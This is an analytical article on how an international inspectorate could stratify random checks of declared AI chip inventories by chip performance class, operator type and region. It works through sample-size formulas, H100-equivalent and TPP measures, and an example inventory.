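# Choosing Strata for AI Chip Inspections by Accelerator Generation, Operator and Region

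## Declared chip inventories and the purpose of sampling them

Accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built to train and run AI models, such as the Nvidia H100 and Google's TPU. Developers need thousands of them for the most capable models, and only a few companies can make them. Several researchers have therefore suggested that states could verify an agreement on AI by keeping accounts of chips, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium. Each state would give an international inspectorate a list of the accelerators on its territory, and inspectors would visit data centers to check the list. Since they could not inspect every chip, they would draw a sample. They could draw it from the whole list, or they could first sort the chips into groups, called strata, by chip generation, operator and region, and set a number of checks for each group.

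No state is known to file a list of this kind with an international body today. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty that would require one, but they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. The case for any particular way of sampling chips therefore rests on proposals like theirs, survey statistics and the practice of nuclear inspectors.

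### What a declaration would list

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty aims to halt work toward AI far more capable than humans. It covers any co-located or networked set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit that expresses a chip's speed as a multiple of an H100's. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the threshold. Each party would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, and an updated one at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, any serial numbers, and the connections between the chips.

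The draft also requires 14 days' notice before any chip moves and keeps broken chips in the inventory until inspectors have certified their destruction. Sampling depends on these rules because, without them, an operator who cannot produce a chip can always claim that it left last week or was scrapped. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, saw the same loophole and suggested requiring sites to hold each chip for a minimum period before shipping it on.

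Baker's own, shorter list appears in an appendix that he says is an illustration, not a policy suggestion. It has states report the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip and of the machines that make such chips. Neither his list nor the register in the treaty draft has a field for the operator. Two other proposals would record a chip's owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a registry of ownership and location that is updated whenever a chip changes hands. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking the owner and location of chips from the factory to their destruction.

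An inspectorate can sort chips into strata only by what the state has recorded about them. To group chips by generation, operator and region, it needs each chip's model, operator and location. It also needs an identifier for each chip so that inspectors can ask for that specific one. From here on, a "declaration" means a list with those four entries for each chip. Each line is an "item", which inspectors draw and check.

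Sampling a declared chip inventory guards against a state listing a chip truthfully and later removing it, or listing it as something it is not. Sampling cannot find chips that were never declared. For those chips and for secret sites, Baker relies on satellite images, tips from insiders, monitoring of chip factories, short-notice inspections of suspect places, and counts of the chips in declared server rooms.

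### Why inspectors would check only some of the chips

Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-center processors in 2023, and Scher and Thiergart wrote a year later that millions of relevant chips existed and that they knew of no central record of them. Baker roughly estimated that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examines 140,000 items worldwide in its yearly inventories, assuming that inspectors take stock at 80 percent of 700 facilities and look at 250 items in each. A full count in one country with a million chips would cover about seven times as many items, and inspectors would have to start again whenever the register changed.

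A full count of chips is impractical because of the labor and intrusion involved, more than the lost computing time. Baker assumed, pessimistically, that each check puts 100 chips out of use for a day. At that rate, 300 checks would reduce the yearly capacity of a country with a million chips by less than 0.01 percent, and even a full count that switched every chip off for one day would reduce it by less than 0.3 percent. Intrusion matters because companies and governments run valuable models and secret data on these machines, and Baker notes that they may see a risk in any inspector who comes close to them. He thinks this worry is manageable, since states accepted the same risk in nuclear inspections, but a full count would keep inspectors near the machines for far longer than a sample would.

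He also says that random draws find false items quickly when a violation requires many of them and the stock of genuine items is not vastly larger. A state would almost certainly escape detection if it needed a dozen chips for something forbidden, but it would have trouble if it needed ten thousand.

Most of the proposals therefore use random samples. In Baker's version, taken from earlier work by Shavit, inspectors name a random set of identifiers for chips that should be at a facility, the operator gives access to those chips, and the inspectors check whether they are there. Scher and Thiergart have inspectors confirm the presence of "a random sample of the expected chips". Baker and colleagues would verify the location and owner of randomly sampled chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) has inspectors compare the identifiers they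 find in a data center with the declared inventory. It mentions sampling only for chip factories, where inspectors would check some chips, perhaps halfway through production, for the required security mechanisms.

None of these passages contains a rule for dividing the sample among kinds of chip, kinds of operator or regions. The treaty draft comes closest, with an article on chip use that calls for "differentiated verification approaches" depending on how likely a cluster is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. But that provision covers the method of verification (for example, more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at a military site), not how many chips to check at each cluster. Baker does calculate how many checks an inspectorate needs, but treats all chips as a single population.

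### An example inventory

A numerical example can show whether the missing rule matters. A hypothetical state declares 980,000 chips in three performance classes, which are groups of models with similar computing power per chip. Nvidia's A100 belongs to the generation before the H100, and Blackwell is the generation after the H100.

| Performance class | Chips declared | H100e per chip | Total H100e | Chips that hold 10,000 H100e |
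|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class | 200,000 | 2.5 | 500,000 | 4,000 |
| H100-class | 380,000 | 1.0 | 380,000 | 10,000 |
| Older (A100-class) | 400,000 | 0.3 | 120,000 | 33,334 |
| All | 980,000 | | 1,000,000 | |

The inspectorate can make 300 chip checks, about one for every 3,300 chips. It wants to notice if 10,000 H100e, one percent of the declared total, are missing or hidden. Computing power is missing when a declared chip is not there, and hidden when the chip is there but is more powerful than declared. For example, a state that declares a Blackwell-class chip as an older one hides 2.2 H100e. The goal quantity, M, is the amount that an inspection must be able to detect. It is similar to the "significant quantity" in nuclear safeguards, the amount of material whose diversion inspectors must be able to notice.

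The figure of 10,000 is defensible, but choosing it is not neutral. Baker assumed that a serious violation would require 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, and noted that Google had trained its PaLM language model on about 6,000 chips in two months. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centers down to about 10,000 H100e on their own, but smaller ones are harder to find.

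Their own treaty would need a much stricter goal, though. It forbids training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and they calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach that limit. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 H100e would take little more than a day if no efficiency were lost at scale. How large M should be depends on what the agreement forbids, but a smaller M requires a much larger sample, as the sample size formula shows.

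### Estimating a total and detecting a loss

Suppose that a state has declared N chips and that a number K of them are false. One chip drawn at random is genuine with probability 1 − K/N. If the inspectorate draws n chips independently, all of them are genuine with probability (1 − K/N)<sup>n</sup>, and in that case the inspectors go home with nothing. Call the largest acceptable chance of that outcome β. The detection probability is then 1 − β, the chance that at least one false chip is in the sample when the goal quantity is missing or hidden. Solving for n gives the number of checks:

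$$n = \frac{\log \beta}{\log(1 - K/N)}$$

This is Baker's formula for a single round of inspection, with his M (the number of chips a violation needs) written as K, since M here stands for an amount of computing power. He applied it to a hypothetical world with 2.5 billion chips, far more than existed, and found that a 90 percent chance of detection would take 58,000 checks a year if a violation needed 100,000 chips and 580,000 if it needed 10,000. When false chips are rare, the number of checks is almost exactly proportional to N/K, so doubling the stock or halving the number of false chips doubles the checks needed.

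In the example, the inspectorate sets β at 0.05, so it wants a 95 percent chance of detection. Suppose it ignores the classes and draws its 300 chips from the whole list. If the missing 10,000 H100e consist of older chips, 33,334 items are false and detection is nearly certain. If they consist of H100-class chips, 10,000 items are false and the chance is 95 percent. If they consist of Blackwell-class chips, only 4,000 items are false and the chance falls to 71 percent. The inspectorate would then need 733 checks to raise the chance to 95 percent.

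The same amount of computing power is missing in each case, and the inspected state chooses which chips to take. Scher and Thiergart design their mechanisms against governments that might spend billions of dollars on evasion. Such a government would calculate these percentages and take the Blackwells, so 71 percent is the figure that describes this inspection, even if the inspection would do better against a careless thief who took old chips.

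An inspectorate may also want to use its sample to estimate how much computing power the country really has, perhaps because the agreement caps the total or the parties distrust the declared figure. To do this, the inspectors record the true computing power of each of the 300 chips and multiply the average by 980,000. Even if every label is true and every chip is in place, random sampling gives this estimate a standard error of about 46,000 H100e. The 95 percent range is therefore roughly 90,000 either way, or 9 percent of the total, which is too wide to reveal a loss of 10,000. The same 300 checks are enough for detection because one empty slot proves that something is wrong, although it doesn't show how much.

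Even if 300 random checks find no false chips, the inventory could still contain thousands. If it contained about 9,700, the checks would still have a one-in-twenty chance of finding none. If all of those were Blackwells, they would amount to about 24,000 H100e.

Strata help with both tasks. Before drawing a sample, the inspectorate sorts the declared items into groups called strata, with each item in exactly one stratum and a separate sample size for each stratum. It has to sort by the declared labels because they are all it knows about the items until its inspectors arrive.

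Stratifying improves the estimate of a total by grouping similar chips together. Much of the error of 46,000 arises because a random draw may include a few too many or too few Blackwells, and fixing the number of checks in each class removes that source of error. The inspectorate should then concentrate its checks in the strata where chips differ most from one another, and make very few in a large group of identical chips.

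That advice can be badly wrong for detecting a loss. However uniform the Blackwell-class chips are, they need a high rate of checking because it takes fewer false items there than anywhere else to add up to the goal quantity. An inspectorate that has 300 checks and wants both an accurate total and a good chance of catching a diversion may have to decide which it cares about more.

All of these figures, and the rest of the example, assume that the inspectorate draws chips independently of one another and that a check always reveals a chip's true type. Baker's formula also uses independent draws, but makes them with replacement, which he calls slightly conservative. The second assumption is hard for inspectors to meet. Baker and colleagues want identifiers that are hard to forge, and Baker would post people at the exits so that nobody can move chips between rooms during a visit.

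Chips are housed in servers at shared sites, so inspectors will check many chips in one place, where the chips are likely to be all genuine or all false. Clustered checks provide less information than the same number of independent checks, so samples must be larger to compensate.

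## Grouping chips by performance

A Blackwell-class chip performs about eight times as many operations per second as an A100, so an inspectorate needs to check Blackwells at a higher rate. It can do this by grouping the listed chips by performance. When items take a lot of work to examine, *Learning to Sample* (Walenz, Sintos and colleagues, 2019) recommends grouping them by a label that is easy to look up beforehand and likely to correlate with the result. A chip's model is such a label, because the declaration lists it and it largely determines the chip's speed. A chip's owner and address are much weaker clues to its computing power.

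### Measuring a chip's performance

The example inventory counts H100-equivalents in the same way as *AI Chip Sales*, a database in which the research institute Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips companies have sold. Epoch AI divides the peak number of dense 8-bit operations that a chip can perform per second by the H100's number. The word "dense" excludes the doubled rate that chipmakers often advertise, which applies only when half of the numbers are zeros. Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because AI companies now use them widely to train and run models. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion of these operations per second and the A100 at 624 trillion, so an A100 counts as 0.32 H100e. The B200, a Blackwell chip, performs 5,000 trillion and counts as 2.53.

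US export controls use total processing performance (TPP) instead, and Scher and colleagues give the formula in their treaty draft:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. This counts as two operations, which is why there is a 2 in the formula. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. With 8-bit numbers it performs twice as many operations per second, but each counts for half as much, so the score stays the same.

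Most chips speed up in this way as the numbers get smaller, so TPP and H100e usually give the same ratios between chips. AMD's MI250X is an exception, because AMD rates it at 383 trillion operations per second with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. US regulators use whichever format gives the highest TPP, so the MI250X scores 6,128, compared with 4,992 for the A100. In H100e, the MI250X scores only 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the A100. A chip with no 8-bit format has the same disadvantage in H100e, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses its 16-bit speed instead.

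Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report from the US think tank IFP, suggested that some American labs might train models this way in 2026 but found no evidence that any had yet done so at scale. If 4-bit training becomes normal, an inspectorate that rates chips by their 8-bit performance will underrate those that are good at 4-bit calculation.

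The table compares six chips by four measures. The H100e and power figures come from Epoch AI. The bandwidth figures are the makers' own specifications, except the figure for Huawei's Ascend 910C, which analysts estimated.

| Chip | H100e | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Rated power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 400 |
| AMD MI250X | 0.19 | 6,128 | 3.3 | 500 |
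| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 0.32 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | about 12,000 | 3.2 | 700 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 700 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.53 | 40,000 | 8.0 | 1,200 |

Ranking chips by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processor, changes the order most. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export limits, as IFP explains, and cut its arithmetic speed to do so. The H20 ranks last by H100e but second by bandwidth, ahead of the H100. Bandwidth matters because a chip generating text often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating.

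Power draw is a poor guide to the performance of a chip or a data center. The H20 and the A100 perform differently but are both rated at 400 watts, and the Ascend 910C has the same power rating as the H100. A data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so one that draws 10 megawatts could contain 12,500 H20s (1,900 H100e) or about 4,200 B200s (10,500 H100e).

The choice among these measures depends on what the agreement limits. Scher and colleagues want to limit training, and they put operations per second first because their training thresholds are set in operations. Their draft also limits memory. It covers any cluster that exceeds either the computing power of 16 H100s or their 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Ten H200s, which calculate no faster than ten H100s but have 141 gigabytes each, would exceed the memory limit. An agreement about the large-scale use of finished models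 would need to give memory more weight. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

H100e and TPP are both adequate for an agreement about training, and they would rarely put a chip in different classes. The MI250X scores low on both. However, all of these figures are paper specifications, and a chip's real speed also depends on the task and the machines around it.

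### The chips that exist

No public register shows how many chips of each model exist. The best substitute is a table of estimated quarterly sales from 2022 through most of 2025, which Epoch AI compiled in January 2026. The stock figures below are the totals for each model, with one correction for Amazon's Trainium2.

| Model | Chips (millions) | H100e per chip | Total H100e (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
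| Nvidia H100, H200, H800 | 4.42 | 1.00 | 4.42 |
| Google TPU v5e | 2.36 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Google TPU v6e | 2.26 | 0.93 | 2.10 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1.60 | 2.53 | 4.05 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.50 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.40 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B, 910C | 1.25 | 0.35, 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Nvidia A100, A800 | 1.02 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia B300 | 0.94 | 2.53 | 2.37 |
| Others | 2.83 | | 1.74 |
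| All | 19.6 | | 17.3 |

Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300) make up 13 percent of the chips and 37 percent of the computing power. The hypothetical state has higher shares, at 20 percent and 50 percent, but its inventory is broadly similar.

The totals are more reliable than the individual rows. For most of the estimates, the top of the 90 percent range is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares some of them with figures the companies later disclosed. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The first estimate for Trainium2 was 2.5 million chips, but Amazon later announced 1.4 million, which is the figure in the table. Huawei's output is more uncertain. One analyst firm projected about 800,000 Ascend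 chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely within China. An inspectorate could use such estimates to notice a wildly wrong declaration, but not one that omits a tenth of a country's Blackwells.

The stock has since shifted toward more powerful chips. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e. The average new TPU, at 2.5 H100e, is now as powerful as a Blackwell.

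### Drawing the boundaries

Sorting by product name is the easiest method, since inspectors can read the name in the declaration. They need the exact model name, because chips of the same generation can differ greatly. The H20 and H100 are both Hopper chips, but it would take nearly seven H20s to match the performance of one H100. Performance can vary even within a model. A B200 in one of Nvidia's GB200 systems, which pair Blackwell chips with Nvidia's general-purpose processors, is rated about 10 percent higher than one sold separately.

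An agreement could also borrow a legal threshold, such as the TPP limits in US export controls. Chipmakers already calculate TPP for every product, and governments have already argued over the definition. But legislators choose these thresholds for trade policy, so they can separate similar chips. Until October 2023, Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China but not the H100, although the two have the same computing power and the H800 only had slower links to other chips. The thresholds are also too low to separate today's chips. According to IFP, the H100 exceeds them almost tenfold, so a class of "controlled chips" would mix H100s with B200s. The controls also change often. The United States restricted the H20 in April 2025 and partly relaxed its controls later that year.

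The cumulative square-root rule, which Tore Dalenius and Joseph Hodges published in 1959, is a standard statistical method for drawing boundaries along a numerical scale. It is designed to make the estimate of a total as precise as possible. If the inspectorate divides its checks among the classes in the best way for that purpose, the standard error is proportional to the sum of W<sub>h</sub>S<sub>h</sub> over all classes, where W<sub>h</sub> is the share of chips in class h and S<sub>h</sub> is the standard deviation of computing power within it.

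Now take a class that covers a range of width d, with chips spread evenly across it at density f. Its share of the chips is fd and its standard deviation is d/√12, so

$$W_h S_h \approx \frac{f d^2}{\sqrt{12}} = \frac{(\sqrt{f}\,d)^2}{\sqrt{12}}$$

The values of √f·d add up to roughly the same total wherever the class boundaries lie. When numbers have a fixed total, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are all equal, so the best classes have equal shares of the cumulative √f.

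Applying the rule means sorting the chips into narrow intervals of equal width, taking the square root of the number in each, keeping a running total of the roots, and cutting that total into equal parts. Here is the calculation for the world stock.

| H100e per chip | Chips (thousands) | Square root | Running total | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.4 | 6,808 | 82.5 | 82.5 | TPU v5e, H20, A100 |
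| 0.4–0.8 | 2,715 | 52.1 | 134.6 | Trainium2, Ascend 910C |
| 0.8–1.2 | 6,801 | 82.5 | 217.1 | H100, H200, TPU v6e |
| 1.2–1.6 | 581 | 24.1 | 241.2 | AMD MI300X |
| 1.6–2.0 | 0 | 0 | 241.2 | |
| 2.0–2.4 | 121 | 11.0 | 252.2 | TPU v7 |
| 2.4–2.8 | 2,551 | 50.5 | 302.7 | B200, B300 |

For three classes, the cuts should fall at one third and two thirds of 302.7, or 100.9 and 201.8. The nearest running totals are 82.5 and 217.1, so the boundaries are 0.4 and 1.2 H100e. These classes are close to the example's division into older, H100-class and Blackwell-class chips.

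The rule assumes that chip performance is spread smoothly, but it is clustered. A boundary at 1.2 puts AMD's MI300X, with 1.3 H100e, in the same class as the B200, although its performance is much closer to the H100's. With 300 checks and truthful labels, the standard error is 4.8 percent of the total without classes and 1.2 percent with the rule's boundaries. Moving the upper boundary to 1.6, in the gap below the TPU v7, reduces it to 0.8 percent. I would use the rule to set initial boundaries, then move each one to the nearest wide gap. Boundaries in gaps also make it easier for inspectors on site to tell which class a chip belongs to.

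### How many classes, and when to check every chip

With the best boundaries that the table allows, the standard error falls from 4.8 percent for one class to 2.1 percent for two, 0.8 percent for three, 0.5 percent for four and 0.4 percent for five. Most of the benefit comes from the first three classes. The later gains also partly overstate the benefit, because they come from separating models whose computing power the inspectorate could look up. If every label were true, the inspectorate could add up the declared figures with no error, and finer classes do little to reduce the error that false labels cause.

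Too many classes also leave too few checks for each. Epoch's sales table lists 23 distinct models, so 300 checks would allow 13 for each. In the example, if 4,000 of the 200,000 Blackwell-class chips were missing, 13 checks would have only a 23 percent chance of detecting a missing chip. Walenz and colleagues guard against a related problem by setting a minimum sample for every stratum, even one whose items look identical. Three classes are enough for a country like the one in the example, and a fourth makes sense once a new generation arrives in large numbers.

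Survey statisticians often examine every unit in the class with the largest units, such as the few biggest firms in a business survey. This is worthwhile when one or two units can decide the result. If a single false item is enough for a violation, inspectors need to check 95 percent of a class to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. If a violation takes two false items, they need to check about 78 percent to have the same chance of finding at least one, and if it takes seven, about 35 percent. Seven Blackwell-class chips exceed the 16 H100e that the treaty draft allows outside monitored sites, so inspectors enforcing that limit by random checks would need to examine about 70,000 of the example's 200,000 Blackwells.

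With a goal quantity of 10,000 H100e, no chip is powerful enough to justify checking every chip in its class. Even a small batch of 100 new chips, at 10 H100e each, would take a third of the 300 checks but could account for only a tenth of the goal quantity.

Sites vary in size far more than chips do. By 2024 xAI had installed 200,000 chips at its Colossus data center, while a small cluster may have a few dozen. The country in the example has a million H100e in total, so at most 100 sites can contain 10,000 or more. Inspectors could visit all of these sites and sample the chips at each.

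### Why a fixed boundary ages

The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. By January 2026 it accounted for less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and the B300 provided most of the computing power that Nvidia sold. Nvidia has since begun to ship its next generation, Rubin, though Epoch AI notes that the company had recorded no Rubin revenue by July 2026.

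Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If the trend continues, a leading chip three years after the B200 will have about 10 H100e, four times as many as the B200. If an agreement defined its top class as everything clearly above an H100, that class would then mix chips as different as A100s and H100s are now. Detection would suffer more than precision, because only 1,000 of the new chips would add up to the goal quantity, compared with 4,000 Blackwells. In a class of 200,000 chips, inspectors would need about 600 checks instead of 150 for a 95 percent chance of finding a false one.

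The bottom of the scale changes more slowly. Developers have used leading chips for the largest models for a median of 3.9 years after release, and the chips remain in use for other work longer. An agreement therefore can't drop old classes when new ones appear, though it can merge them.

The treaty draft has no sampling classes, but Scher and colleagues leave many technical details to annexes and expect that the parties may change even the training thresholds after the agreement takes effect. Class boundaries would fit in such an annex. The parties could agree on the method for setting the boundaries and leave the calculation to the inspectorate, which would update them yearly and add a class whenever a new chip has, say, twice the computing power of the strongest one in the top class. The goal quantity should stay in H100e throughout, so that changing the classes doesn't change what the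 agreement forbids.

The inspectorate should not calculate boundaries from a state's own declaration, because the state could then move them by changing what it declares. World sales data are rougher but harder for one country to manipulate. The inspectorate should also record each chip's exact model so that it can regroup old results and compare them with new ones.

### Confirming a chip's class on site

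The calculations so far assume that a check always reveals a chip's true type. No known published trial has measured how often inspectors would identify the type correctly, so what follows is inferred from how the hardware works.

A server's label and appearance are the quickest evidence of which chips it holds. Most Blackwells come in racks of 72 that look nothing like an eight-chip H100 server. Inspectors who check both would catch clerical mistakes and crude substitutions, but a government willing to cheat can print false labels and change casings.

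A serial number is better if the manufacturer confirms which model it sold under that number, because this ties the chip to a record that the inspected state doesn't control. But the operator can copy a genuine number onto another chip or alter the software that reports it, so inspectors can rely on the number only if it is difficult to separate from the hardware.

Inspectors could also time a benchmark, a standard calculation such as multiplying large 8-bit matrices. They would have to disconnect the server from the network first, or the operator could send the work to a faster machine elsewhere. A chip never reaches its full rated speed, but the gaps between classes are wide enough for the test to distinguish them anyway. A B200 has to reach only 40 percent of its rated speed to match an H100 running at its full rating, and an H100 has to reach only 32 percent to match an A100. The test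 could not reliably separate an H100 from a TPU v6e, whose ratings differ by 7 percent, which is another reason to keep them in one class.

An operator can slow a chip down but cannot make it faster than its hardware permits, so a fast benchmark result is strong evidence that a declared B200 is not an H100. A slow result from a declared A100 proves little, since the chip could be a throttled B200. Power readings have the same limitation. A chip that draws 1,200 watts is not an A100, but one that draws 400 watts could be any model.

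Inspectors would have to look at the hardware itself to rule out a stronger chip. A Blackwell package contains two large pieces of silicon and an A100 has one, so removing the heat sink or taking an X-ray should show the difference. Either method would take the server out of service for some time, and operators would object to it more than to a timed benchmark. The inspectorate could run the benchmark on every sampled chip that the state declares as Blackwell-class, and save physical examinations for a few of the chips declared as old. If inspectors identify only half of the disguised chips they check with simpler tests, they need about twice as many checks to keep the same chance of detection.

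## Grouping chips by operator and by region

Who can let inspectors in and how far they must travel depend on a chip's operator and location, which are hard to infer from its model. Grouping chips by operator or region does little to improve the estimate of total computing power, but it helps the inspectorate budget for slow or expensive sites and avoid neglecting places where chips could easily disappear. Both groupings need more careful definitions than performance classes do, because a chip has only one model but may be connected to several companies.

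### Owner, operator and user

A chip's owner has title to it, its operator runs the server that contains it, and its user runs programs on it. One company often fills all three roles. But when Anthropic trains a model on chips it rents from Amazon, Amazon is the owner and operator and Anthropic is the user.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. Google alone has about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, and its own TPUs provide almost 4 million of them.

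A list of chip users looks very different from a list of chip owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading AI developers owned or rented at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100e used, December 2025 | 90 percent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
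| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX, some with partners |

OpenAI probably used more computing power than any other developer, but it would barely appear in a list of chip owners. Google appears in lists of both owners and users, but its AI lab, DeepMind, used only about a third of the company's computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), Google rents out much of the rest or uses it elsewhere in the company. Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100e, a little under a third of the world's total.

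An inspectorate concerned about dangerous training runs would most like to know who is using each chip, but users change too quickly for a register that the state updates every few months. OpenAI's computing power, almost all of it rented, grew about 17-fold in two years, and SpaceX has begun renting out data centers that it built for its own models. A cloud company can assign the same chip to several customers in one day. Inspectors also cannot tell who is renting a chip by looking at it. They would have to audit contracts and usage logs, which is a different kind of inspection.

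The owner changes less often but may be unable to help inspectors, because a lender or investment fund can own chips that none of its employees have seen. The US Commerce Department's short-lived AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 allowed for still more roles. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists five that may fall to different parties: owning the data center, guarding it, owning the computing hardware, securing the systems and having access to the computing power.

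Chips should be assigned to strata by operator rather than owner. The operator is the party whose staff administer the server and can take it out of service, and inspectors need those staff to produce a particular chip. The declaration should also name the owner, so that inspectors can check the operator's report against the owner's purchase records.

Published ownership figures come fairly close to this definition. Epoch AI assigns chips to companies without strict legal criteria and counts rented computing power toward the cloud company that supplies it. It also counts some jointly owned chips toward the technology company. Its 70 percent figure is therefore a reasonable guide to the share that hyperscalers operate, although they also rent some capacity from smaller clouds.

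### Four types of operator

Nearly every operator is a hyperscaler, another commercial operator, a research institution, or a military or intelligence agency. "Hyperscaler" needs a numerical definition, since people don't always count Oracle as one. An agreement could apply the term to any corporate group with at least 5 percent of the state's declared computing power, or 50,000 H100e in the example. Counting whole groups prevents a company from falling below the threshold by dividing its chips among subsidiaries.

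The other commercial operators include smaller clouds such as CoreWeave, AI developers with their own servers, and ordinary companies such as banks. Research institutions are universities and public laboratories, except those that work on weapons.

Suppose that the 980,000 chips in the example belong to these types of operator:

| Operator | Blackwell-class | H100-class | Older | All chips | Total H100e |
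|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | 140,000 | 240,000 | 220,000 | 600,000 | 656,000 |
| Other commercial | 50,000 | 100,000 | 120,000 | 270,000 | 261,000 |
| Research | 4,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 84,000 | 55,000 |
| Military or intelligence | 6,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 26,000 | 28,000 |
| All | 200,000 | 380,000 | 400,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The hyperscalers' share is slightly lower than Epoch AI's estimate of their global share. The rest of the split is an assumption, and no public data would show whether the military share is realistic.

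Joint ventures are the first difficulty in grouping chips by operator. Outside investors or developers partly own some of the data centers that xAI built, and the same will be true of Meta's planned Hyperion site. Inspectors can't tell whom to contact from the size of each partner's stake, so the state should list the chips under the partner that administers the servers. If the venture has its own technical staff, it is itself an operator and counts toward the corporate group that appoints its managers.

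In a rented hall, the landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, and tenants install their own servers. The tenant is the operator, but the landlord controls access to the building, so the state must also require landlords by law to admit inspectors. One building may contain chips from several types of operator, which lets inspectors check chips from several strata in one visit.

Resold capacity is easy to count twice. Microsoft rents computing power from smaller cloud providers and resells it to its own customers, so both companies might list the same chips, or neither might. The smaller provider should list them if its staff run the servers.

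A commercial cloud that serves a defense ministry is harder to classify. In 2022 the US Department of Defense chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Such work can run on servers shared with ordinary customers, or in separate rooms where every technician needs a security clearance. The owner and even the hardware may be the same in both cases.

The best test for whether chips are military or commercial is who can refuse inspectors entry. If inspectors need permission from a military or intelligence agency to enter the room, the chips belong in the military category, whoever owns them. Chips that a ministry rents from the general pool stay in the commercial category, because otherwise a chip's category could change within hours. However, a government can turn a commercial room into a military one by changing the rules for entering it. The parties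 could require the state to list its restricted rooms in advance and explain any large increase, but they should also avoid giving it a reason to reclassify rooms.

### What the type of operator predicts

No published study compares how well different types of operator keep track of their AI chips, so the claims below are inferences from how these organizations work.

Hyperscalers probably have the best records, because they manage hundreds of thousands of similar servers with software and need to know which machine has failed and where it is. Smaller commercial operators' records will vary more. Some of these operators have used their chips as security for loans, so a lender may hold a separate inventory that inspectors can compare with the declaration. University records are likely to be patchier, since many departments buy their own equipment and keep it long after the grant that paid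 for it has ended.

Good records reduce the inspector time needed per check, but the number of chips at the site matters more. Suppose that a visit takes two inspector-days of travel and preparation and that each check takes a tenth of a day. Thirty checks at a hyperscaler's data center would take five days, or one-sixth of a day each. Five checks at a university would take two and a half days, or half a day each, which is three times as long. This comparison overstates the data center's advantage, because thirty checks clustered at one site generally provide less information than thirty spread across several.

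Access terms differ for other reasons. A cloud company has to protect its customers' data, and a commercial AI developer will want to hide its models and the layout of its clusters. Most universities have less to hide, although some do confidential work for companies. Military operators may have excellent records but refuse to show them.

It is hard to estimate which operators are most likely to cheat. A large public company has many employees who might report a false declaration, and it could lose foreign investors and customers. But it could also hide a large violation more easily. In the example, the goal quantity of 10,000 H100e is 1.5 percent of the hyperscalers' computing power, compared with 18 percent for research institutions and 36 percent for the military, and a missing 1.5 percent could look like ordinary bookkeeping errors.

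These estimates of risk are also weak because a government trying to hide chips could order a trusted company to cooperate. If inspectors check trusted operators less often, a sensible government would hide its chips with them. Differences in cost and access are better grounds for treating operators differently, since inspectors can measure them and publish the reasons.

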